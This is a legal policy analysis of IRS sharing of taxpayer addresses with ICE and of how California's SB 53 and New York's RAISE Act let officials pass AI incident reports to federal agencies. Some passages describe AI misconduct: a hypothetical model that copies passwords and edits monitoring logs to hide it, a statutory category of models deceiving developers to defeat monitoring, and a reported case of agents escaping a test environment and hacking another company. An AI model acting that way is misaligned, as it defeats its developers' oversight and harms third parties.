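The IRS assured immigrants that it would not use their tax returns to help deport them. When it introduced Individual Taxpayer Identification Numbers in 1996, it said they were for tax purposes only. In November 2024 it repeated that no federal law authorised disclosing tax information for immigration enforcement. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus brief reports that people using these numbers filed about 3.8 million returns for 2022 and paid $17.3 billion in tax.

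The brief also cites two amendments that failed in the Senate in 2006. One would have helped the Department of Homeland Security find employers with suspicious payroll records, and the other would have opened tax information for civil and criminal cases against immigrants. The brief argues that these proposals would have been pointless if section 6103(i)(2) already allowed such sharing. This argument is only partly convincing, because section 6103(i)(2) covers criminal cases and both proposals went further. Their failure suggests that Congress did not want the IRS to help with deportation in general, but it is weaker evidence that Congress opposed IRS help in a criminal investigation of someone who had defied a deportation order.

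### The exceptions for terrorism and intelligence

After the September 11 attacks, Congress widened the disclosures that section 6103 allows, through a law passed mainly to give tax relief to victims' families. The IRS may now give federal law-enforcement agencies return information about a terrorist incident, threat or activity if they request it in writing. A parallel provision lets intelligence agencies use such information to collect or analyse intelligence about terrorism. Both kinds of agency need a court order for information the taxpayer supplied. The IRS can also alert law-enforcement agencies on its own initiative. The powers were originally temporary, but Congress extended them several times and made them permanent in 2008.

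The intelligence provision is less strict than the ordinary criminal one. A criminal investigation may end in a trial, where a defendant can ask how the government got its evidence. Intelligence analysis usually doesn't reach a courtroom, so an improper request is less likely to come to light.

Even so, the provision allows disclosure only for terrorism, and only to people working on it personally and directly. An intelligence agency could not use it to study a company's technology or to help the military choose a supplier. The national-security exception in the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act is far broader.

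### The agreement of April 2025

In February 2025 the press reported that homeland-security officials wanted the IRS to provide the addresses of 700,000 immigrants. Several immigrant groups sued on March 7. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem signed a memorandum of understanding. The departments relied on section 6103(i)(2) because the March order against information silos required agencies to follow existing law and so could not have authorised the transfer.

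Deportation is a civil process, which section 6103(i)(2) does not cover. The agreement therefore cited a law that makes it a crime to wilfully stay in the country after a final order of removal. ICE would request the addresses of people under criminal investigation for that offence. For each person, it would give a name and address, the tax years, the date and case number of the removal order, the specific reason for the request and the identity of the investigating officers. The IRS promised to check every request and return any that did not qualify.

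On paper, the agreement followed the statute closely and in some respects required more. But the IRS now accepted requests for addresses alone, even though a version of its staff manual dated April 17, ten days after the signing, still listed such requests as invalid. The departments finished a separate agreement on implementation on April 18.

Acting IRS commissioner Melanie Krause resigned in protest, according to Bramwell's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026) reports that several other officials also left over the agreement.

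ICE also obtained immigrants' addresses from the Social Security Administration, which gave it tens of thousands in February 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent*, a summary of a later lawsuit. In *Community Economic Development Center of SEMA v. Bessent* (2026), a filing in that case, the plaintiffs allege that much, if not all, of the Social Security Administration's information about immigrants comes from protected tax filings. If they are right, ICE had received information that originated in tax records before the IRS agreement.

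### 1.28 million requests

In the summer of 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026), the government's lawyers acknowledged in court that sharing on this scale was unprecedented.

The IRS developed an automated procedure to handle the requests rather than reviewing them one by one. The procedure had two ways of matching ICE's file to IRS records. The one that produced more matches looked for the same name and taxpayer number, most often a Social Security number. If both matched, the IRS released the address in its files without comparing it with the one ICE had supplied. For ICE's address, it checked only that the field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could be a postal code.

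In August, the IRS matched 47,289 people, fewer than 4 percent of those ICE had asked about, and sent ICE their addresses. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the IRS made 42,695 of these matches, about 90 percent, using names and taxpayer numbers.

Some of the addresses in ICE's file were useless. They included "Failed to Provide", "Unknown Address", "NA NA" and the names of jails or detention centres without a street. According to Shaw's *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*, a federal judge later wrote that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received a taxpayer's address.

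On February 11, 2026, the IRS's chief risk and control officer, Dottie Romo, admitted to the courts in a sworn declaration that the agency had answered requests that contained incomplete or insufficient addresses. The declaration corrected the government's earlier statements. Romo estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the 47,289 people were affected. Bramwell notes that *The Washington Post* had already reported the problem, citing three people familiar with the matter.

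Two weeks later Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal district court in Washington found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times". Her figure is far larger than Romo's estimate of how often ICE had supplied a visibly defective address, because she counted every disclosure that the IRS had made by matching numbers without confirming that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address. She read the law as requiring the IRS to check that a request was complete before releasing anything, so a disclosure made without that check was unlawful even if the address in ICE's file later turned out to be genuine.

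The address condition makes an agency show that it already knows something specific about the person, and it gives the IRS a second way to catch a mistake. This check is useful even though ICE already had a name and number for these people, and a Social Security number identifies someone better than an old address does. A wrong match could send immigration officers to a stranger's home, and the Congressional Hispanic Caucus brief points out that 26 surnames account for a quarter of the Hispanic population.

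ICE also had trouble meeting the condition on recipients because it named the same employee on all 1.28 million requests, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus' *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026). The government argued that an officer could be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that began with a high-level view of the agency's data. That might describe an analyst looking for patterns, but one person could hardly have worked directly on more than a million criminal cases. The employee was probably named to receive the file and pass it on.

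### Two rulings from one appeals court

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for Washington, ruled on the arrangement twice in 2026. It refused to block the agreement in February, then in September upheld an order that blocked the IRS from using its procedure. Both decisions were unanimous, and Judge Patricia Millett sat on both panels.

| | February 24: the agreement | September 8: the procedure |
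|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Immigrant groups, in March 2025 | A tax-advice nonprofit, a small-business association and two unions |
| What the court examined | The text the two departments signed | The way the IRS processed ICE's file |
| Standing to sue | Likely, for at least one group | Yes |
| Reviewable agency action | No, because the agreement restated existing duties | Yes, because the procedure departed from the agreement's requirements |
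| Likely lawful | Yes | No |
| Result | The court refused an injunction | The court kept an injunction in place |

The immigrant groups in the February case argued that section 6103(i)(2) does not allow the IRS to release an address by itself. Edwards wrote for the court that the text was "crystal clear" against them. He reasoned that the section covers all information except what the taxpayer supplied, and that a taxpayer's identity, which includes the address, does not count as information the taxpayer supplied. The groups objected that it was absurd to require an agency to provide an address when it was asking for one. He replied that the agency might have an old address and want a newer one, or want to confirm the one it had.

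The court gave little weight to the IRS's earlier reading. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to the agency that administers it. The IRS had told taxpayers for decades that it would not share addresses in this way, but that promise rested only on its interpretation of the law, and once it changed its interpretation, taxpayers had only the statute to rely on. The same could happen to anyone who relies on an agency's assurance of confidentiality.

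Edwards also stressed that the section does not permit "freewheeling disclosure". ICE's requests had to contain an address it knew to be the taxpayer's, and the government had told the court that an agency must make a good-faith effort to supply the last address in its files. Before the court ruled, the IRS admitted that it had not always insisted on an address. But the groups had challenged only the agreement, so the court left that issue for another case and wrote that it expected the IRS to keep its word.

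The evidence came from the other case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. On November 21, 2025, Judge Kollar-Kotelly suspended the IRS's policy and forbade further disclosures to ICE unless they strictly followed the statute. She read "personally and directly engaged" to exclude someone who merely relayed information to colleagues.

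The appeals court agreed in September that the procedure was probably unlawful for at least two reasons: it did not require ICE to supply any address for the taxpayer, and it did not limit disclosure to people directly engaged in an investigation. Public Citizen, which represented the groups in the February case, adds that the procedure let ICE obtain information without showing that it was relevant. According to Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* (2026), the judges noted that any random five or nine digits would be enough.

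The two rulings are compatible because the February decision allows the IRS to release an address in response to a valid request, and under the September decision these requests were not valid. If ICE had sent the IRS a real address, a named investigator and a specific reason for each person, the IRS would have had to answer. Neither ruling settles the lawsuits, since both concerned temporary orders and the court had to decide only who was likely to win.

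The first group of plaintiffs was at a disadvantage because it sued before ICE had received any addresses from the IRS, so it could challenge only a document that closely copied the statute. The plaintiffs who won had evidence from tens of thousands of completed disclosures. A court may therefore be unable to judge whether an agency is following a sharing clause until the agency has shared something.

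### The government's arguments and the First Circuit

The government's best argument, which prevailed in February, is that a judge would be changing the law by requiring a court order for these disclosures. Congress wrote that the IRS "shall" disclose information after a valid request, and it required a court order in other parts of section 6103 but not in this one. The government also denied that it had adopted an unlawful policy, calling the defective disclosures an "inadvertent misapplication" of a policy of answering only valid requests.

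During the argument over the IRS's procedure, a government lawyer told the judges that the lawsuit did not challenge how the programme actually worked. Millett replied that Romo's declaration was "exhibit A", as Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reported. Her answer seems right, because the declaration described a rule that the IRS had built into its matching system and applied to the whole file. The system never compared addresses because it was designed that way, not because an employee forgot to check one.

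The government also complained that the injunction interfered with criminal investigations by creating a "pre-clearance regime", in which the IRS had to notify the district court before making further disclosures. The appeals court answered that the IRS could file its notices under seal, and that the government had no legitimate interest in investigations that broke the statute. It added that if the statute's conditions made investigations harder, the government should take that up with Congress.

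A separate case in Massachusetts concerns what ICE does with the addresses it already has. In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, Talwani (2026) ordered ICE and its parent department on February 5, 2026 not to look at, copy, use or act on the information. She found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping addresses for criminal investigations separate from its civil work. The main weakness of any limit on use is that the same agency, and perhaps the same officer, may pursue both the permitted and the forbidden purpose, and an address is equally useful for either.

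The government appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. In its August brief, summarised in *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (Shaw, 2026), it repeated that the agreement merely restated the law and urged the court not to disagree with the D.C. Circuit's February ruling. It also denied that the disclosures had harmed anyone, arguing that noncitizens must already tell the Department of Homeland Security where they live. That argument is hard to reconcile with ICE's request for 1.28 million addresses, which suggests that the department often did not know where people lived or did not trust the addresses it had.

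Immigrant-rights groups warned the First Circuit that the department had already assessed more than $84 billion in civil fines against over 100,000 noncitizens and intended to use tax data to expand the programme. Section 6103(i)(2) would not permit that use, because the fines are civil.

The First Circuit heard the case on October 7. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the criminal exception could let it target nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court had not ruled when the article appeared. A decision against the government could conflict with the February ruling in Washington, depending on whether the judges object to the agreement itself or only to ICE's handling of the addresses. A conflict would make Supreme Court review more likely.

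### What stopped the sharing

Resignations did not stop the IRS from sharing addresses with immigration enforcement. Krause announced in April that she was leaving, and the IRS sent the addresses in August. Her departure may have alerted the public, but it also removed someone who opposed the transfer, much as William Lane Austin's forced retirement removed an obstacle at the Census Bureau in 1941. The officials who later told the press about the defective requests, and the one who described them under oath, had more effect on the lawsuits. Kollar-Kotelly had suspended the sharing almost three months before they came forward, but their evidence made the suspension harder to overturn.

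The wording of the statute mattered more, because a judge can check whether a request contains an address and can ask whether one employee was directly engaged in 1.28 million investigations. If section 6103(i)(2) had only required disclosures to be "relevant to law enforcement", the IRS could have sent the same file and would probably have won in court. The conditions also limit the scale of sharing, because an agency can use software to fill in an address field or copy the same reason into a million forms, but it would still need enough investigators to work on a million cases.

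The plaintiffs also needed standing to sue. In the February case, one of the groups, Somos Un Pueblo Unido, described members who filed taxes, had outstanding deportation orders and risked arrest if the IRS gave ICE their addresses. The court accepted this at an early stage without requiring the members' names, although the group would have to identify specific members later. The government contested standing in all three cases. In a February 2026 brief, it argued that the Center for Taxpayer Rights had not shown that the agreement obstructed its core activities, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. The D.C. Circuit rejected the government's position in September, as Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reported.

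If the court had accepted that argument, the address condition would have remained in the statute, but nobody in that case could have enforced it. An AI developer could more easily show harm from the release of its own report, and could afford the lawyers. But it would need to know about the release, and the taxpayers' groups learned of ICE's plans only because the press reported them. A developer that sells to the government might also prefer not to sue it.

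Congress has done less than the courts. Eight senators wrote to the two departments the day after Romo's declaration became public, and Democrats on the House tax committee asked the Treasury's tax inspector general to investigate. At a hearing in March, the chief executive of the IRS mostly declined to discuss the disclosures because of the lawsuits, but alluded to "mandatory responsibilities" to share data. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could settle the dispute by amending section 6103(i)(2).

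Penalties and damages may do little for the people whose addresses ICE received. At $1,000 for each violation, 42,695 unlawful disclosures would cost the government about $43 million. But the IRS could argue that it had misread the law in good faith and cite the February ruling in support, at least on whether it may release addresses alone. Prosecutors would have to prove that an official acted wilfully. The appeals court may have been trying to rule out such excuses in September, when it warned that the IRS was "on notice twice over" and that its staff faced "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosures. Such a warning is most useful for preventing further transfers.

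The loss of trust could cost the government far more than damages. The Budget Lab at Yale projected that weaker tax confidentiality could reduce federal revenue by $313 billion over a decade, as immigrants stopped filing returns. The government disputes the Massachusetts plaintiffs' claim that they have already lost revenue from fewer filings. But in 2004 the IRS's own commissioner, Mark Everson, who had previously helped to run the immigration service, told Congress that any sharing with immigration authorities would discourage people from paying tax.

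The D.C. Circuit upheld the requirement of advance notice because unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy" (quoted in FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, 2026). ICE was not a party to the Washington case, so the November order stopped the IRS from sending more addresses but did not stop ICE from using those it had received in August. No court order restricted ICE's use of those addresses until Talwani's, about six months after the transfer. Her order can keep ICE from opening the file again, if ICE obeys it, but officers may still remember addresses they have seen, and the order cannot undo any arrests already made.

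## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Judge Kollar-Kotelly could stop the IRS from sending addresses to ICE because she could check ICE's requests against conditions listed in the tax code. The state AI incident laws give a judge much less to check. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets officials send incident reports to any part of the federal government once they have considered the risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, lets officials send more kinds of documents and decide whether to consider the risks. Neither law limits what a federal agency may do with a report after receiving it.

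The two laws share much of their wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. New York's changes to California's rules on sharing information mostly gave officials more freedom. Illinois has since enacted its own law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states.

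### What each state receives

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any company that trains one must report critical safety incidents. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must send risk summaries or, in New York, ownership disclosures.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
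| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred |
| Internal-use risk summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Employee reports | To the Attorney General | None under the act |
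| Ownership disclosure | None | Every two years, and after a transfer of ownership or other material change |

The full text of the California act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The RAISE Act uses the same four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and the result is death or bodily injury.
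- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

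Developers have to report only the last kind before anyone is harmed. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft, although a security agency would want to know about it.

The reports can be brief, and a cautious lawyer could probably fit one on a single page. The form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of a model.

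The internal-use risk summaries may be more valuable to a security agency. They describe the dangers a company sees in using its own models, possibly including unreleased ones, and companies submit them regularly even when nothing has gone wrong. An agency that read them for a year could follow how the most capable systems were developing at each large company.

California's employee reports come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop such an employee from telling the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. The same protection applies to reports to "a federal authority", and the act doesn't limit which one. An engineer could therefore report directly to the FBI, and no rule on California's files would restrict what the FBI did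 with the report.

New York's ownership disclosures have little to do with incidents. The 2026 amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more. Each developer also names three contacts, who must handle questions from the office "or other governmental entities". An agency looking into foreign investment in AI could use the ownership lists, and the contacts would help any agency follow up on a report.

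### California's sharing clause

SB 53's sharing clause, section 22757.13(e), covers both employee reports and incident reports. The recipients it allows include "the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". As written, "appropriate" applies only to state agencies, so an official has to consider whether a state agency is a suitable recipient but not whether a federal one is. The federal government includes the FBI and the National Security Agency as well as the Department of Commerce.

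Officials must "strongly consider" four risks before sharing a report, including risks to trade secrets and national security. This duty could lead a careful official to delete a technical detail or send the file more securely. But the decision is still up to the official, and the four risks do not include the recipient using the report for another purpose. National security could also be a reason to share, if an official thinks a federal agency needs to know about a dangerous model.

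The duty is also hard to enforce. SB 53 does not require officials to write down their reasons. They also do not have to keep a list of what they have sent, as the IRS must, or notify the developer, as the Energy Information Administration had to notify oil companies. A developer in California might never learn that a federal agency had its report. If it did, it would still have to show that officials had not considered something strongly enough.

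When the Attorney General publishes annual figures on employees' reports, SB 53 requires him to leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. The clause on sharing the original reports with federal agencies does not list that confidentiality among the risks he must consider first. Other whistleblower laws may protect the employee's name, but SB 53 expressly does so only in the published figures.

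The public-records exemption doesn't fill these gaps. The Legislature wrote it with outsiders in mind. The California constitution requires the Legislature to justify any limit on public access to official records, and the act's justification is that disclosure "to the public" could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Once a federal agency has a copy of a record, requests for it fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions, and California cannot change that law.

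### Why the clause leaves out the summaries

The sharing clause does not mention internal-use risk summaries. A separate rule requires the Office to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports related to internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". Together, the two provisions could mean the summaries must stay in the Office.

The section's structure supports that reading. The sharing clause names two kinds of document, while the public-records exemption in the next subdivision names all three. Courts often infer that a legislature meant to leave out an item that appears in one list but not in a neighbouring one. The need-to-know rule would also be rather pointless if the Office could send the summaries to any interested federal agency.

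But the act never forbids the Office to share the summaries, and permission to send some documents does not necessarily rule out sending others. The omission could also be a drafting mistake. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the summaries were added in the same round of amendments that changed who would receive incident reports. The bill's digest calls the summaries assessments of risk from "internet use", and nobody corrected this before the Governor signed the bill, so the drafters do not seem to have checked every reference to them.

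A complete ban would also make the act hard to enforce. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to send a compliant summary, and he could hardly judge whether it complied without reading it. He would presumably count as someone with a specific need to know. The rule does not limit "personnel" to the Office's own staff, so a federal investigator might qualify by the same reasoning.

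SB 53 is probably best read as letting the Office show a summary to a particular person who needs it for a particular task, but not routinely pass summaries to federal agencies. This limit is the closest either law comes to a firewall. It depends on officials reading an omission as a prohibition, and SB 53 gives developers no express way to enforce it.

### A cybersecurity centre with federal members

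The Office of Emergency Services already works with federal security agencies every day. It leads the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks. Under its governing law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the centre includes representatives from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. Its state members include the Highway Patrol, the Military Department and the State Threat Assessment Center.

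The centre must operate "in close coordination" with the state's threat-assessment system and Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre. This includes sharing cyber threat information it receives from private companies. The Governor's office has listed expanding the centre's role as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence among its recent steps on AI and security (Governor of California, 2026).

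Developers file their SB 53 incident reports and internal-use risk summaries through a secure portal linked from this centre's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The page does not show that the centre's federal members can open the files. The need-to-know rule should keep them out of anything related to internal use unless they have a specific reason to look. But SB 53 has no such rule for an incident involving a model that a company has already released.

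An incident report that describes hacking is arguably also cyber threat information from a private company, which the centre has to share. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so an official could argue that the duty to share still applies. But the centre's own law also requires it to safeguard sensitive information and preserve business confidentiality, which is a reason not to share the report.

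In an earlier version of SB 53, the Attorney General administered the reporting system, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. The Legislature later moved the reports from the Attorney General, who is California's chief law-enforcement officer, to the state's emergency-services office. The move may protect confidentiality less than it seems to, because the office's own cybersecurity centre has federal agents among its members and the Attorney General kept the power to forward reports.

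The California law that sets up the centre creates a real firewall for other AI information. By January 1, 2027, the centre must produce a playbook for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity, under which companies that supply AI services to the state will have to report certain threats and vulnerabilities. "Notwithstanding any other law", nobody may pass on cyber threat information shared under the playbook except to approved state employees and contractors. The rule has no federal exception, so on its face it excludes even the centre's FBI and Homeland Security members.

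The odd result is that a developer that reports a security flaw under the playbook gets much stronger protection than one that reports, under SB 53, a model that deceived its own monitors. The playbook rule is one sentence long, so SB 53's drafters could easily have written a similar one. But a rule that strict could stop the state from passing a company's warning of an attack in progress to the FBI.

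### New York's wider discretion

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the new office send incident reports and internal-use risk summaries to "other governmental entities". The act does not define the phrase, which plainly includes federal agencies and, as written, could include other states and foreign governments.

Under the act, officials should consider factors such as how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues, legal obligations, the need to coordinate and the availability of information. Most of these are reasons to share. The office must also consider sending documents to the state's Attorney General. The act's only provision on the dangers of sharing is that the office "may consider, at its discretion", the four risks that California's officials must strongly consider, so an official could ignore all four without breaking a rule.

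New York's rule on internal access is also weaker. California requires "all necessary precautions" and a specific need to know, whereas New York requires "all reasonable precautions" and restricts the reports to personnel "authorized to know". The office can simply grant authorisation, but whether someone needs a document is a question of fact that others can dispute, at least in principle.

New York's public-records exemption seems to cite the wrong section. It covers risk assessments that developers send under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's exemption has the same structure and cites the correct section, so New York's drafters probably moved the duty and forgot to update the reference. Another provision exempts "any report" that the office transmits to another governmental entity, but the same subdivision distinguishes reports from summaries.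 A newspaper could therefore argue that the act doesn't expressly exempt the summaries. A court might well treat this as an obvious slip and protect them anyway.

The exemption does not mention ownership disclosures. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed one, without the contact details, but the act has no rule on whether the office may release the owners' names or send them to another agency.

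The office could repair much of this itself. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules to carry out the act and lists "sharing plans and protocols" among the subjects that new requirements may cover. The office could, for instance, adopt a rule against sending a report until the recipient agrees in writing to use it only for the incident in question. The rule would be easier to withdraw than a statute but firmer than the kind of assurance the IRS gave taxpayers about their addresses.

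New York has one practical advantage. The office that receives AI reports is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and the RAISE Act does not give the FBI or the military a seat in it. Its officials may therefore be more reluctant to share the reports than their counterparts in California, even though New York's statute is weaker. This is a guess about how officials will behave, and the office has not yet started work under the act.

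### Reporting to a federal agency instead

Both laws let the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own incident reporting. A developer that declares that it will follow the federal standard can then do so instead. The federal standard must be at least roughly as strict as the state's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

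Neither condition concerns confidentiality, so a federal rule that sent every report to the intelligence agencies could qualify if it required companies to report enough. Under this route, the federal government also receives the report first, so no state official has to consider any risk beforehand.

California may accept a federal rule that does not require any report to the state, in which case the Office might never hear of an incident. New York, by contrast, requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report "concurrently" with sending the original to federal authorities. This keeps the state informed and lets its officials notice if the federal agency does nothing, but it does not make the federal copy any more confidential.

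Large developers that use this route would still have to send their internal-use risk summaries to both states. California requires the summaries in a different section of its law, and New York limits the substitution to incident reports.

A developer that distrusts federal agencies can choose not to use the federal route, unless federal law requires it to report to them anyway. The statutes let the states designate a federal rule but don't require it, so a state could refuse to designate one until there are limits on how the reported information can be used. Whether a state can refuse a federal agency's demand for reports the state already holds is a separate question.

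SB 53 also makes it easier for federal agencies to keep information from California. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract barred a company from disclosing what its model did on a military network, the state might never receive a report. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". New York copied this exclusion but not the contract clause. California could therefore learn little about how federal agencies used AI models, even though those agencies could read its reports about the companies that developed them.

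### One report under each law

Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased model to maintain its own software. On Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers find that the model copied passwords to other machines and, to hide this, has been editing the logs that the developer's monitoring system reads. No test provoked this behavior, and nobody has been hurt.

The company must first decide whether it has a critical safety incident. The model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test, but the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is harder to establish. Secret access to other machines could help a model escape its developer's control, so filing is safer, though a company that preferred to stay silent would dispute that this condition is met.

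In New York the deadline is Thursday, March 4, assuming the company recognised the incident when it found it. The company's report briefly describes the incident and notes that it involved internal use. The office can forward the report the same afternoon to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI or the National Security Agency. It doesn't have to consider the company's trade secrets, give a reason or notify the company. The office also has the names of three people at the company who must answer the federal agency's questions.

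In California the company has until March 16 to file through the portal on the cybersecurity centre's page. Because the report concerns internal use, the need-to-know rule should restrict who sees it inside the Office. The sharing clause still applies, since the report is about a critical safety incident. Officials must consider carefully whether the report reveals a weakness in the company's monitoring that an attacker could exploit. They can send the report without that detail, or leave it in if they decide CISA needs it to warn other companies.

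The company will probably describe the episode again in its next internal-use risk summary, perhaps with a fuller account of what the model can do. New York is legally allowed to forward that summary, but California arguably is not.

This difference helps the company very little, because it has to file in both states. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and both laws require a summary of the same assessments. A federal agency that could not get the summary from California could ask the office in New York, so a company covered by both laws in practice gets only the protection of the looser one.

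Neither act governs the report once a federal agency has it. CISA might use it to help contain the damage, then pass it to a military unit interested in a model that can hide its actions. Only federal law could prevent that. The receiving agency could also bypass the report and ask the company for the altered logs, from which it would learn much more.

If the model had put lives in immediate danger, the company might have to inform a police force directly, before any state official had decided whether to share anything. California and New York have the same 24-hour rule for such cases.

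### How the two laws compare on the five protections

| Protection | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | Yes, for incident reports, summaries and employee reports | Yes, for incident reports; doubtful for summaries because of a wrong cross-reference; not provided for ownership disclosures |
| Limits on sharing | Weak: officials must "strongly consider" risks; need-to-know rule for internal use; sharing clause omits summaries | Very weak: officials "may consider" risks; sharing clause includes summaries |
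| Limits on use by recipients | None | None |
| Immunity from compulsory process | None | None |
| Penalties for officials who disclose | None | None |

The last three rows describe what the acts themselves provide. General state law may help in some cases, for example through rules that protect information an official received in confidence. But a company would have to build that argument from other statutes, whereas a census respondent can point to a single section of Title 13.

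Both acts penalize only developers. A large developer that fails to report an incident can owe up to $1 million in either state, and up to $3 million for a later violation in New York, but neither act penalizes an official who sends the report to the wrong agency. The RAISE Act also creates no private right of action, so a developer would need another legal basis to sue over a transfer.

The lack of a purpose limitation may be the main weakness of both laws, and it is also the easiest to fix. Both legislatures could have added a clause allowing recipients to use a report only to respond to the incident it describes or to reduce similar risks. A state might not be able to punish a federal official who ignored this limit, but it could require a written promise to follow it before sending the report.

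### The case for letting officials share

State officials will sometimes need federal help quickly. If a model gives someone expert help in making a biological weapon, an emergency-services office may not have the scientists or classified intelligence to judge how serious the threat is. If a foreign government is behind a theft of model weights, the FBI can investigate abroad in ways the Highway Patrol can't. An office that first had to find a statutory exception allowing it to share the information could lose critical hours.

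The California Legislature gave a similar reason for requiring the reports, finding that timely reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when advanced capabilities may threaten the public. A report that never left the Office would do little to serve that purpose, since many of the agencies able to respond are federal.

Sharing can also improve federal policy. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California's experience can give the federal government real-world evidence for its own rules. They want the state to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. Their argument supports giving federal policymakers figures and lessons, which rarely need to identify a company.

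The emergency argument is stronger because it justifies sending an identifiable report to a security agency, but only if the agency can help and only for that purpose. The sending official could limit how the report is used by including a standard sentence in the covering letter, which would take almost no time. The open wording of the two acts goes well beyond what an emergency requires.

Open sharing may also make the reports less useful, because a company that expects its report to be shared has a reason to write as little as the law allows. Both acts forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but developers can still leave out details until the reader asks for them.

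### Practice under SB 53 so far

SB 53's first large test produced no mandatory report. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack did not meet the act's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is plausible under the act's definitions, since an autonomous cyberattack generally has to cause, or risk, catastrophic harm before it counts. The following month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

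Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore sought information from OpenAI itself. His office opened an investigation in September and then served an investigative subpoena, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, accusing it of obstructing his investigations and of developing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld the full list of incidents it knew about.

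No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show what an investigator wants. Bonta sought internal details about every incident, far more than the four items on California's reporting form. Even a perfect firewall around SB 53 reports would not have stopped him from demanding those details. The act's rules on public access and sharing also do not cover material he obtains by subpoena, because that material is not an SB 53 report.

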